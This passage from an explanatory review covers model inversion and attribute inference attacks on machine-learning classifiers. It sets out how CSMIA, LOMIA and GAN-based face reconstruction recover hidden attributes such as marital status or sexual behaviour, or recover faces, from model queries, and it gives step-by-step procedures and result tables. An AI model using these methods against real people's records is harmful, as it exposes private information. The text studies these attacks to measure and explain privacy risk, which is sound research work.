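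|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson attack (2015 black-box form) | Yes | Yes | No | Marginal | Confusion matrix |
| Yeom attack (for classifiers) | Yes | No | For the true label | Marginal | A threshold for the membership test |
| CAI | Yes | No | For the true label | None | None |
| Weighted CAI | Yes | No | For the true label | Conditional | None |
| CSMIA | Yes | Yes | For the predicted label | None | None |
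| LOMIA | Yes, for many people | Yes | No | None | Not used directly, but the attacker could compute the confusion matrix |

### Results on three datasets

Mehnaz and colleagues compared CSMIA and LOMIA with the Fredrikson attack on the marriage survey, the steak survey and the Adult dataset, which contains US census records. The Adult models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute was whether the person was married. The researchers removed a field that listed people as "husband" or "wife" because it would have made the attack trivial.

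On the marriage survey, the attacker again looked for people who had watched pornographic films, and on the steak survey for people who drank alcohol. Drinking differs from the other attributes because about 80% of respondents had the positive value.

| Data and target model | Attack | Recall | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage survey, decision tree | Fredrikson | 4.3% | 20.5% | 0.00 |
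| | CSMIA | 49.4% | 25.4% | 0.11 |
| | LOMIA | 59.1% | 21.1% | 0.04 |
| Marriage survey, neural network | Fredrikson | 0.03% | 16.7% | 0.00 |
| | CSMIA | 40.2% | 22.6% | 0.05 |
| | LOMIA | 40.6% | 22.6% | 0.05 |
| Adult, decision tree | Fredrikson | 22.4% | 88.1% | 0.30 |
| | CSMIA | 45.4% | 86.0% | 0.44 |
| | LOMIA | 44.8% | 86.4% | 0.44 |
| Adult, neural network | Fredrikson | 21.3% | 85.4% | 0.28 |
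| | CSMIA | 44.3% | 86.3% | 0.44 |
| | LOMIA | 44.8% | 86.2% | 0.44 |
| Steak survey (alcohol), decision tree | Fredrikson | 100% | 80.4% | 0.00 |
| | CSMIA | 51.5% | 84.6% | 0.10 |
| | LOMIA | 74.4% | 84.3% | 0.15 |

The marriage survey shows the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms on real data. Against the decision tree, the Fredrikson attack correctly identified 131 people who had watched the films and wrongly flagged 509 others. CSMIA correctly identified 1,490 and wrongly flagged 4,373. CSMIA found about eleven times as many people who had watched the films, and a somewhat larger share of those it flagged were correct, but its additional false alarms lowered its accuracy to 61%, compared with 78% for the Fredrikson attack.

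The word "somewhat" matters because 19.8% of the respondents had watched such films, so flagging people at random would give 19.8% precision on average. Against the neural network, where the Fredrikson attack had a single true positive, CSMIA reached 22.6% precision. It flagged 5,372 people and was correct for 1,212 of them, while the same number of random flags would be correct for about 1,064 on average. The difference is too large to be luck, but an attacker learns little from it about any one person. Mehnaz and colleagues concede that the results on this network are "not significantly better" than random guessing.

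CSMIA flagged 94% of the 5,014 respondents whose marital happiness the network got wrong whichever answer was filled in, and this group made up most of the people it flagged. It flagged only 3% of those for whom both answers gave the right label. So the attack came close to a crude rule that anyone whose marital happiness the network mispredicts has watched pornographic films.

The results on the Adult data are much stronger. Against the decision tree, the Fredrikson attack correctly flagged 3,788 people as married and wrongly flagged 511. CSMIA found twice as many married people. Its counts were exactly the same as the Fredrikson attack's among people for whom only one marital status gave the right label, so the difference came from people for whom both gave the same label. In those cases the Fredrikson attack uses the prior, which slightly favours "single". CSMIA uses the confidence scores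 instead, which added 3,876 correct flags and 733 wrong ones.

LOMIA did equally well on this dataset without using confidence scores. Its attack model for the neural network relied only on income. It labeled 8,773 people as married, exactly the number who earned more than $50,000, so it had evidently learned to label high earners as married and everyone else as single. This result is less impressive because the attacker already knew everyone's income, which was the true label, and could have tried that rule without querying the neural network.

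Kabir and colleagues later tested both attacks on neural networks trained on the Adult data, newer census data and hospital records. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 71%, compared with about 50% for always guessing the same value.

On the steak survey, the Fredrikson attack guessed "drinks alcohol" for all 331 respondents, which guaranteed perfect recall for drinkers without distinguishing them from non-drinkers. CSMIA's precision for drinkers was about 4 percentage points above their share of the survey. It was more useful for finding the rarer non-drinkers. It identified 40 of the 65, but also labelled 129 drinkers as non-drinkers.

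The researchers also tried to infer which of four age groups each respondent belonged to. The Fredrikson attack put everyone in the most common group, 30 to 44, and was right for 28%. CSMIA was right for 47% and LOMIA for 40%. The decision tree correctly predicted the steak preferences of 96% of the respondents it was trained on, which suggests that it had memorized many of them. CSMIA should work best on such a model, because it relies on how the model handles records it has already seen.

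### How reliable is a single match?

LOMIA depends on the assumption that if only one value gives the right label, that value is the real one. Mehnaz and colleagues checked how often this held for each target model:

| Target model | People with a single match | Value correct |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage survey, decision tree | 2,387 | 1,555 (65%) |
| Marriage survey, neural network | 1,011 | 564 (56%) |
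| Adult, decision tree | 9,263 | 7,254 (78%) |
| Adult, neural network | 9,960 | 7,430 (75%) |
| Steak survey (alcohol), decision tree | 49 | 48 (98%) |
| Steak survey (age group), decision tree | 75 | 72 (96%) |

The steak survey figures are striking but cover few people. For the marriage survey's decision tree, the 65% accuracy is lower than guessing "no" for everyone with a single match, which would have been right 85% of the time. The matches still carried some information, since 24% of those matched to "yes" had watched the films, compared with 15% of the whole group.

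About a third of the examples used to train that attack model were therefore wrong. This may be why LOMIA did worse than CSMIA against this tree, with an MCC of 0.04 compared with 0.11. Mehnaz and colleagues say the two attacks perform comparably, which is true of the other three models of marriage and income but not of this one.

### When other attributes are missing too

All these attacks are easiest when the attacker knows everything except the sensitive attribute, and Jin and colleagues point out that most studies assume this. Mehnaz and colleagues extended CSMIA to targets who are also missing other attributes. The attacker tries every possible combination of values for those missing attributes and counts how many lead the model to predict the right label with each value of the sensitive attribute. The attacker then picks the sensitive value with the higher count, using confidence scores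 to break ties. This method treats all combinations as equally plausible, whereas the 2014 warfarin algorithm weighted them by how common they were.

On the Adult data, hiding one or two more attributes made little difference to CSMIA's success but greatly increased the number of queries. Attacking everyone in the training data took 70,444 queries when only marital status was missing, and more than 118 million when occupation and capital gains were also missing. That is a serious obstacle if the service charges for each query.

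LOMIA needs no extra queries when some of a target's other attributes are missing, because its attack model can work with whichever ones are available. It performed about as well with nine other attributes missing as with none. In the attack model for the Adult decision tree, income accounted for 90% of total input importance, so the missing attributes hardly mattered. *Model Inversion Attack with Least Information* (Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz, 2023) presents an attack that assumes even less knowledge and reports performance similar to that of the best earlier attacks.

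Missing information weakened the attacks more on the steak survey. When the attacker had to infer age group and alcohol use together, the MCC for alcohol fell from 0.10 to 0.07 for CSMIA and from 0.15 to 0.01 for LOMIA.

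## Why does success depend on the correlation between label and attribute?

The label is evidence about a hidden attribute only if, among people with the same known attributes, it is more common with one value of the attribute than with another. Bayes' rule shows this when an attacker compares two candidate values, t₁ and t₀:

Pr[t₁ | v, y] / Pr[t₀ | v, y] = (Pr[t₁ | v] / Pr[t₀ | v]) × (Pr[y | v, t₁] / Pr[y | v, t₀])

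The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which the attacker has before using the label. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is all that the label adds. The table shows the same man on a high dose, with the same 10% prior. Only the two confidence scores change, and we again treat them as true probabilities.

| Confidence in "high dose" with the variant | Confidence without it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the variant if his dose is high | Chance if his dose is low |
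|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 66.7% | 1.2% |

With scores of 0.70 and 0.70, the model is fairly confident, but the attacker learns nothing because the dose is equally likely with or without the variant. With 0.90 and 0.05, the ratio of 18 outweighs the nine-to-one odds against the variant, so "variant" becomes the better guess. The CYP2C9 result in the warfarin study resembles the middle row, where the evidence is weak and the prior is strong.

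### When the known attributes explain the correlation

A correlation between a label and an attribute across the whole population can be useless to the attacker. For example, a genetic marker might have no effect on how much warfarin a person needs, but be more common in a group whose members tend to need more of the drug for other reasons.

| | Men | With the marker | High-dose men with the marker | Low-dose men with the marker |
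|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Population B | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 430 of 1,100 (39%) | 170 of 900 (19%) |

An attacker who does not know which population a man belongs to can use his dose to guess whether he has the marker, since 39% of high-dose men have it and only 19% of low-dose men do. But if the attacker knows that the man belongs to population A, the chance that he has the marker is 10% whatever his dose, because the dose only helps in guessing his population.

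An attack can also succeed when the label and the attribute have no overall correlation. If a marker raises the dose that younger men need and lowers the dose that older men need by the same amount, the overall correlation may be zero. An attacker who knows a man's age and dose can still learn something about whether he has the marker.

### What the model learned and what it returns

A strong dependence in the population helps an attacker who queries the model only if the model has learned it and reflects it in its outputs. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, but the model doesn't use the genotype and returns 0.70 whichever value the attacker enters. CAI then can't distinguish between the genotypes. The man's dose is still strong evidence about his genotype, and an attacker who knows the medical literature could use it without the model.

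A model trained on a small dataset can also learn a dependence that exists there by coincidence but not in the population, as probably happened with the steak survey.

A model that returns only the label "high" or "low" gives the same answer for scores of 0.80 and 0.60, so the label doesn't reveal the weak dependence for this man. Scores of 0.90 and 0.05 produce different labels. Even a weak dependence can change the label for someone close to the boundary between the classes, and LOMIA trains its attack model on such people.

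### Influence: how often the output changes

In *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2016) calculated exactly how much a one-bit output can reveal in a simple case. They define the attacker's advantage as the difference in success rate between two games. In the first, the attacker receives part of a record, queries the model and guesses the sensitive attribute. In the second, the attacker guesses without the model.

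In this description of the warfarin attack, only the attacker with the model receives the patient's stable dose. That attacker's advantage therefore includes whatever someone with medical knowledge could infer from the dose alone, so it overstates the model's contribution.

Their main result for black-box attacks covers models whose inputs and output are all yes-or-no. The influence of input i is the share of all possible records for which flipping that input changes the output:

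Inf_i(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with input i flipped)]

The attacker knows the other inputs and the model's output for the real record, and tries both values of the missing input. If the two outputs differ, only one matches the known output, so the attacker is certain to be right. If they are the same, the attacker has to guess and is right half the time. The overall success rate is

Inf_i + (1 − Inf_i)/2 = 1/2 + Inf_i/2

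The advantage over a coin toss is thus half the influence, and no other attack can do better. This holds however the model was trained. If the influence is zero, the owner could delete the input without changing any prediction.

The proof assumes that all combinations of inputs are equally common, and that the attacker knows the model's own output instead of the person's true label. Real data rarely meet either condition, but the result shows how much the rule inside a model matters. Take a model with 101 inputs:

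- If it returns whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd, every input has an influence of 1 and the attacker is always right.
- If it returns the majority answer, an input matters only when the other 100 split evenly. This happens for about 8% of records, so the attacker is right about 54% of the time.
- If it returns "yes" whenever at least one input is "yes", an input matters only when all the others are "no". The attacker gains practically nothing.

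In the odd-or-even model, each input on its own is uncorrelated with the output, yet an attacker who knows the other 100 inputs can always recover it. Measuring the overall correlation would therefore not reveal this leak. However, a single mistake among the known attributes reverses the attacker's answer. If each of them has a 1% chance of being wrong, the success rate falls from 100% to about 57%. Wu and colleagues call this effect "invertibility interference".

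*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* reached a different conclusion about influence. According to Kabir and colleagues' summary, it found that the attacker's advantage first grows with influence and then shrinks. The two results probably differ because *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* counts only how much more accurate an attack is on training records than on other records. A very influential attribute is easy to infer for everyone, so this difference can shrink even as the attack improves.

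A one-bit limit offers less protection if the attacker can see inside the model. Wu and colleagues proved that, for any fact about the hidden input, someone can build a model whose layers pass on only one bit at a time and still reveal that fact to an attacker who inspects the right bit. Their construction checks every possible hidden input, so it needs about 2ⁿ layers for n hidden bits. The construction shows what is possible in principle but does not resemble a real model.

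### Extracting correlations from the model

Weighted CAI needs a conditional prior, which depends on how the sensitive attribute relates to the known ones. An attacker may be able to get some information about this relationship from the model. For instance, a regression model contains each input's effect with the other inputs held fixed. An attacker who also knows how strongly each input correlates with the label overall can compare the two, and the difference depends on how the inputs correlate with each other.

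Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye (2021), in *Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, turned this kind of leak into a form of distribution inference. Their attacker knows the distribution of each variable, how each input correlates with the label, and how the owner trained the model. The attacker then tries to infer whether the correlation between two inputs is negative (below −1/3), low, or positive (above 1/3).

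Some of this is possible without the model. If two inputs have correlations a and b with the label, the correlation between them must lie within

ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If a and b are both 0.9, the range is 0.62 to 1, so the answer has to be "positive". If both are zero, the range is −1 to 1 and the attacker learns nothing.

To use the model, the attacker generates thousands of synthetic datasets that fit the known facts but differ in the unknown correlation, and trains a model on each. The attacker next trains another classifier to recognise the correlation from the confidence scores these models give to 100 synthetic records. The attacker then sends the same 100 records to the target model and applies the classifier to its scores.

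A model trained to predict a label learns little about inputs that do not help predict it. In tests on synthetic data with two inputs, a random guess was right 33.3% of the time, and the attack was right 56.0% of the time without the model. Access to a neural network raised the attack's accuracy to 82.3%, and access to a logistic regression, a simpler model, raised it to 95.6%. When neither input had any real correlation with the label, accuracy against the logistic regression was only 47.2%.

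Hiding the logistic regression's confidence scores and returning only labels reduced the attack's accuracy only slightly, from 96.0% to 90.8%. Each label gives the attacker one bit, but many queries together show where the label flips.

Further tests used real data on footballers, US communities and molecules, with three inputs at a time and five correlation ranges instead of three. The attack on logistic regression was right 71% to 79% of the time, compared with 28% to 29% for an attack that didn't use the model. With three ranges, the gap was smaller, and for neural networks trained on the molecules, the attack that didn't use the model did better (67.8% against 56.3%). Most real correlations are weak, so guessing "low" is often right even without the model.

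To infer a person's hidden attribute, the attacker generates synthetic people with the extracted correlations. The attacker then finds those who resemble the target in known attributes and label, and averages their values of the hidden attribute. Creţu and colleagues tried this on the footballers, dividing the values of each hidden attribute into three equally common ranges.

| Method | Accuracy |
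|---|---|
| Random draw from the marginal prior | 35.3% |
| Fredrikson attack | 38.4% |
| Synthetic people without the extracted correlations | 41.8% |
| CSMIA | 46.5% |
| Synthetic people with the extracted correlations | 49.8% |

The extracted correlations were worth 8 percentage points. The lead over CSMIA is small considering how much more this attacker knows in advance.

### Where the gap in confidence comes from

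CAI and CSMIA use neither a prior nor an explicit correlation, but they still depend on the correlation between the label and the attribute. If most high earners in the training data are married, the model gives "high income" a higher confidence score when the attacker fills in "married" than when the attacker fills in "unmarried". Kabir and colleagues therefore argue that the gap between the two scores depends on how often each value occurs with the label.

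The experiments used US census records from 2019, where the model predicted income and the attacker inferred marital status, and Texas hospital records, where the model predicted the type of surgery and the attacker inferred sex. Each source provided 19 training sets with different label-attribute correlations, ranging in strength from 0 to 0.9. The accuracy of both CSMIA and LOMIA rose steadily once the strength of the correlation passed about 0.2 in the census data and 0.3 in the hospital data. The sign of the correlation made no difference, because swapping the names of the two labels reverses it.

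Each of these training sets had equal numbers of both labels and of both attribute values. In such data, a correlation of c means that a share (1 + c)/2 of the people with a given label have the same attribute value. If c is 0.5, 75% of high earners are married and 75% of low earners are single. An attacker who guesses "married" for every high earner and "single" for everyone else is right 75% of the time without querying the model.

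On the Adult data, CSMIA did little more than guess that high earners were married and everyone else was not. In Mehnaz and colleagues' attack on the decision tree, it labelled 99% of high earners as married and fewer than 1% of everyone else. It was right for 24,749 of the 35,222 people, while guessing from income alone would have been right for 24,686.

The same rule explains why CSMIA was more accurate for high earners than for low earners (87% against 65%), even though the tree predicted low incomes better. In these data, 86% of high earners were married and 65% of low earners were single, so income was better evidence of marital status for high earners. Mehnaz and colleagues found the result surprising and took it as evidence that attribute inference does not depend on a model's predictive power in the way that reconstructing a face does.

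How heavily a model relies on an attribute is a poor predictor of how well an attack can infer it. Watching pornographic films accounted for 7.3% of total input importance in the marriage survey's tree, and marital status for 9.6% in the Adult tree, yet the attacks worked far better on the Adult data.

### Correlation or memory?

CSMIA is based on a different explanation, that the model has memorized the person's true record. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists overfitting, correlation and influence as factors that help attribute inference.

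Both explanations predict success on typical people, so we need the exceptions to tell them apart. If a married person has a low income, a model that has memorized their record should favour "married", while one that has learned only the general pattern should favour "single". In the Adult training data, CSMIA correctly inferred the marital status of just 127 of 9,328 married people with low incomes and 67 of 1,208 single people with high incomes. The decision tree had trained on all of these people, so memorization can have played only a small part in the attack's success.

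Another test is to attack people whose records were not in the training data, which should weaken an attack that relies on memorization. Mehnaz and colleagues found their attacks equally effective on these people. A more direct test would be to change one person's attribute in the training data, retrain the model and see whether the attacker's guess changes.

In the steak survey, however, the tree's single matches gave the right age group 96% of the time, which is hard to explain unless the tree had memorized its respondents. Memorization may therefore matter more than correlation in small, overfitted models, and correlation may matter more in models trained on tens of thousands of records.

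### Why some groups are more exposed

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Using the LOMIA attack on a neural network trained on the Adult dataset, Mehnaz and colleagues correctly inferred marital status for 85.9% of women but only 62.4% of men. Among racial groups, accuracy was highest for Black people, at 78.2%.

They looked for a cause but found no consistent one. The share of people for whom a single match gave the right answer was similar for women and men. The neural network predicted women's incomes more accurately than men's (92.4% against 81.4%), but differences in its accuracy did not explain the gaps between racial groups. Dibbo and colleagues also studied group differences and, according to Kabir and colleagues, found no consistent factor either.

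This attack relied only on income, so its 85.9% accuracy for women is roughly the share of women who fit the income rule. The attack would be highly accurate on a group made up mostly of single people with low incomes, even if income revealed nothing further about anyone in it. *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* similarly warns that simply applying existing membership inference attacks to each group can exaggerate the differences between groups.

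Kabir and colleagues varied the correlation to test whether it causes the attacks to succeed. They built nine versions of the census data, strengthening the correlation between income and marital status among women while weakening it among men. The attacks did better on whichever group had the stronger correlation.

A group can also be exposed because of its makeup. Kabir and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate overall because more of them applied to competitive departments, though they often did better than men within individual departments. Similarly, women could be more exposed than men mainly because more of them are nurses, if the label reveals a lot about nurses.

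### Finding exposed groups without the sensitive values

An attacker cannot calculate a group's label-attribute correlation directly, because the attribute is the missing information. Kabir and colleagues estimate it from the model's confidence scores, using a measure they call the angular difference. For income and marital status, it works as follows:

1. Query the model twice for each person in the group, once with "married" and once with "single".
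2. Keep the people for whom the model predicts the right income both times.
3. Plot each person as a point, with one confidence score on each axis.
4. Fit one straight line to the high earners' points and another to the low earners' points.
5. Measure the angle between the two lines.

If marital status hardly affects the scores, the lines run in similar directions. If the correlation is strong, high earners' scores drop mainly when the attacker fills in "single", and low earners' scores drop mainly with "married", so the lines diverge. The researchers prefer the angle between the lines to a direct comparison of the scores because most of the scores are between 0.95 and 1 whatever the attacker fills in. The lines depend more on the less certain cases, where the difference shows.

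To test the measure, they divided census records into 51 groups, one for each state and Washington, D.C., and gave the groups correlations ranging in strength from 0 to 0.5. They then compared the groups' ranking by angular difference with their ranking by attack success. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.88 for CSMIA and 0.91 for LOMIA. A ranking based on a separate dataset with a different distribution was no better than chance.

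On ten groups of hospital patients, however, the rank correlation was about −0.92, so the order was almost exactly reversed. Kabir and colleagues reply that a reversed ranking can still be useful, but this is true only if the attacker knows it is reversed. Otherwise, the attacker would target the safest groups. The reversal may have happened because the angle has a sign, and the researchers gave the hospital groups positive correlations and the states negative ones.

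The attacker can then attack only the groups that look most exposed:

| Data and grouping | Share of people attacked | CSMIA accuracy, everyone | CSMIA accuracy, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, by state | 5% | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Hospital records, by patient status | 10% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| Adult, by occupation | 10% | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| Adult, by occupation, type of work, race and sex | 10% | 70.0% | 86.7% |

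Kabir and colleagues describe the census gain as 17%, a relative figure equivalent to about 11 percentage points. The gain was nearly the same for neural networks with two, three or four hidden layers, as one would expect if the data matter more than the model's design.

The formula (1 + c)/2 implies that the income rule should be right for about 62.5% of people in the census data, where the average correlation is about 0.25, and for nearly 75% in the two or three states with the strongest correlations. CSMIA was no more accurate than that in either case. The attacker could use the model to choose which states to target, but the model did not improve the guesses about people in those states.

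The Adult result is more realistic because the correlations in those data were not altered. The strength of the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.55 across occupations. Some of the gain could still come from choosing groups in which nearly everyone has the same marital status.

In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis (2025) points out that attacks on anonymized data often target only a fraction of people, such as outliers, and argues for measuring both precision and recall. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues study the same problem for individuals instead of groups in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*

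## How can a class label alone yield a face?

The attacks described so far start with most of a person's record and infer what is missing. Typical instance reconstruction starts with only a class label, which in face recognition is a person's name. The attacker searches for an input that the model assigns to that class with high confidence.

Faces suit this attack because the label is a person's name, and a person's identity determines nearly everything about how their face looks in a photo, except for things such as pose, lighting and expression. A high warfarin dose, by contrast, is weak evidence about a man's genotype.

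### The 2015 attack

Fredrikson and colleagues used 400 black-and-white photographs of 40 people, ten of each, and trained their models on seven of the ten. Each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the attacker knows none of them. The attack works like this:

1. Start with an image in which every pixel is 0.
2. Get the model's confidence that the image shows the target.
3. Calculate how that confidence would change with each pixel (the gradient).
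4. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
5. If necessary, clean up the image by removing noise and sharpening it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the confidence is high enough, 100 steps have brought no improvement, or the search reaches 5,000 steps.

Leaving out the clean-up, each step replaces the image x with

x + λ · ∇f_y(x)

where f_y(x) is the confidence in class y, ∇f_y(x) is its gradient, and λ is the step size, here 0.1.

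The researchers attacked three models. The simplest, softmax regression, has no hidden layers and scores each person with a weighted sum of the pixels. One person's weights therefore form a crude template of their face. The first step of the attack roughly adds the difference between the target's template and the average template to the blank image. The other two models were small neural networks, and only the last needed the clean-up step.

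| Model | Error rate on new photographs | Average steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
| One hidden layer | 4.2% | 3,096 | 22 minutes |
| Two hidden layers (autoencoder) | 3.3% | 4,729 | 12 minutes |

To test whether the images were recognizable, the researchers showed them to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction next to five photographs and had to pick the matching person or answer that the person was not there. Random guessing among the six answers would be right 17% of the time. For softmax regression, workers were right 75% of the time overall, and they identified the target in up to 87% of the line-ups that included the target. Accuracy was lower for the other two models but still at least twice that of guessing.

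The paper also reports almost 95% accuracy for "skilled" workers, but it counts workers as skilled only if they got at least 75% of their answers right, which partly explains the high figure. The line-ups were fairly easy, because the other faces were random and a beard or glasses could rule several of them out. The test shows that the reconstructed faces resemble the real people, but not closely enough to pick a stranger out of a crowd.

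### Why the method fails on deep networks

The more accurate models in 2015 gave blurrier faces, and the method fails on deep networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three deep networks that recognized 1,000 celebrities, and none of the reconstructions passed as the right person. The target networks assigned the images to the right people, but a human sees only meaningless patterns in them.

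Nearly all possible combinations of pixels look like nothing recognizable. A network is not trained on such images, so it has not learned to give them low confidence. A search that can change any pixel therefore finds one of these images long before it finds a face.

Zhang and colleagues solved this by giving the attacker a model of what faces look like. The attacker first collects public photographs of other people and uses them to train a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from real photographs, and the generator learns to fool it. After training, most values of z produce a plausible face. The attacker then searches over z instead of over pixels, minimizing

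−D(G(z)) − λ · log f_y(G(z))

Here G(z) is the generated image and D is the discriminator's realism score. The first term favours realistic images, and the second favours images that the target network assigns to the target person. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers set it to 100.

They counted a reconstruction as a success if a separate face-recognition network assigned it to the right person out of the 1,000.

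| Target network | Pixel search | Generator without the target network | Generator with the target network | Same, right person in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% | 76% |

The generator alone produces realistic faces that don't depict any specific person, so the successes must come from information in the target network. Their source is less clear when the attacker already has a photograph with the middle of the face blocked out. In that case, the generator alone succeeded for 34% of people by filling in the gap plausibly, compared with 78% to 82% when the attacker also used the target network.

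Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why the generator helps so much. Realistic images form a thin surface (a manifold) within the space of all pixel combinations, and the gradient mostly points away from it. If J is the matrix of how each pixel responds to each number in z, a small step in z changes the image by approximately

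−η · J Jᵀ · ∇L

where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the pixels. Multiplying by J Jᵀ discards every part of the gradient that leads off the surface. In ordinary networks, very little is left. The cosine of the angle between gradient and surface was only slightly higher than for a random direction, which has an expected value of about √(k/d) for a surface with k dimensions among d pixel values. With k = 100 and d = 10,000, that is 0.1. Averaging the gradients of several slightly altered copies of the image cancels some of the noise, and Peng and colleagues improved the leading attacks this way.

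### Better generators and less access

In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), Chen, Kahla and colleagues changed Zhang and colleagues' attack in two ways. First, they used the target network to label the public photographs and trained the discriminator to predict those labels as well as to spot fakes, which pushes the generator to keep the features the target network relies on. Second, they searched for a range of z values for each person, since many different photographs can show the same face. Success against face.evoLVe rose from 31% to 81%. The earlier attack scored lower here than in Zhang and colleagues' own test, probably because Chen and colleagues averaged over five reconstructions instead of keeping the best one. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) also aimed for varied images of each class.

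These attacks need the network's parameters to calculate gradients. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, showed that an attacker can work with only the predicted name. The attacker generates faces until the model gives one the target's name, then tests many points at a fixed distance around that face's z. The attacker averages the directions of the points that get a different name and moves the opposite way, away from the class boundary. Once every point at that distance gets the target's name, the attacker increases the distance and repeats the process. The search ends when the attacker can't find a larger sphere that fits inside the class, which should put z near the centre of the class. Kahla and colleagues report better results than an earlier attack that used confidence scores, and results comparable to attacks with full access.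 *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) replaced the search with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, which produces images for a given label directly.

Today's leading attacks work at higher resolution. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes three: PPA, IF-GMI and PPDG. All three start from StyleGAN-2, a face generator trained on photographs of people who do not appear in the private data. PPA tries many random faces, keeps those with the highest confidence, improves them over about 50 steps, and then keeps those that still score well after random changes such as cropping. IF-GMI also adjusts the generator's internal layers, and PPDG retrains the generator slightly on its own best results.

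*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.9% success for PPA against an undefended network trained on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) reports raising success on a similar network from 82.3% to 96.9% by changing the loss and taking steps ten times as large. Both results assume full access to the network.

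### Predictive power and vulnerability

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model's predictive power and its vulnerability to inversion go together. Their theorem covers attribute inference as well as faces. For a face, the sensitive attribute t is the whole image and there are no known attributes v. They define the predictive power of t for a given v and y as

U = E[log f(y | v, t) − log f(y | v)]

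The first term is the log of the model's confidence in the true label when it is given t, and the second is the log of its confidence without t. The average, E, is over the values of t that really occur with this v and y. If one model's U is at least as high as another's for every label, the attacker's estimate of t is at least as close to the truth with the first model.

The proof takes a few lines of Bayes' rule, and rearranging it gives

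distance from truth to the attacker's estimate = distance from truth to the prior − U

where "distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. U is therefore exactly how far the model moves the attacker from the prior towards the truth. For the invented man on a high warfarin dose, with confidence scores of 0.80 and 0.60 and a 10% prior, U is about 0.006 bits. For a network that names any of 1,000 equally common people with complete confidence, it is about 10 bits.

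The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the conditional prior and applies Bayes' rule exactly, whereas a real attacker learns the prior from other people's photographs and runs a search that can get stuck. Predictive power here means how much t contributes to predicting the label, not test accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, attacks generally worked better on networks with more predictive power. But two of the networks that Smith and colleagues tested had nearly equal test accuracy, 94.3% and 95.0%, and the standard attack succeeded 82.3% of the time on one and 39.1% on the other, which had a defence. The theorem therefore implies that a good model must contain information an ideal attacker could use, but it doesn't establish how much a real attacker can extract.

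*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* instead ties vulnerability to overfitting. Zhang and colleagues say the difference comes from that paper's assumptions, under which the attacker knows the full joint distribution and tries to infer an attribute in a specific training set.

### What does a good reconstruction prove?

A convincing face could be a blend of the target's photographs, a product of patterns the generator had already learned, or a copy of one training image. Only a copy would reveal a particular record.

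Inversion usually produces images typical of the class. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of inversion, in which the attacker works from messages sent by a system that checks training labels. The reconstructions looked typical of their class but were no closer to the original images than a simple class average was. They scored 12.4 decibels on a measure of pixel similarity, where higher is closer, and the average scored 12.6. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) scored attacks on how well they recover individual training images. Earlier attacks did poorly and often produced several near-copies of the same reconstruction.

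The generator's contribution is easiest to see with handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues attacked a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4, using generators trained only on 5 to 9. When the target was "0", the older attack tended to produce a "6", the closest match its generator could make, and the network classified it as a "0". The newer attack was able to produce an actual "0".

A face generator can supply plausible details unrelated to the target. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the generator alone matched the target on wearing glasses 78% of the time, and adding the target network raised this to 90%. For sex, adding the network raised the match rate from 51% to 74%. Results also depend on which public photographs are used to train the generator. Chen and colleagues' success rate against VGG16 fell from 72% to 36% when they used photographs from Flickr instead of the same celebrity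 collection.

### Does the scoring overstate success?

The percentages above mostly come from a second classifier, which researchers train on the same private photographs as the target network. Zhang and colleagues introduced this test because the target network can classify an image as a particular person even when the image resembles no one. The test relies on the assumption that if a different network also classifies the image as that person, the image must show them.

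Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that this assumption is often false, because images that fool one network tend to fool others trained for the same task. They collected reconstructions that did not look like the target, and the second classifier still accepted 89% of them, compared with 0.9% of unrelated photographs they had paired with random names. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since a failed reconstruction may still look more like the target than a random stranger does.

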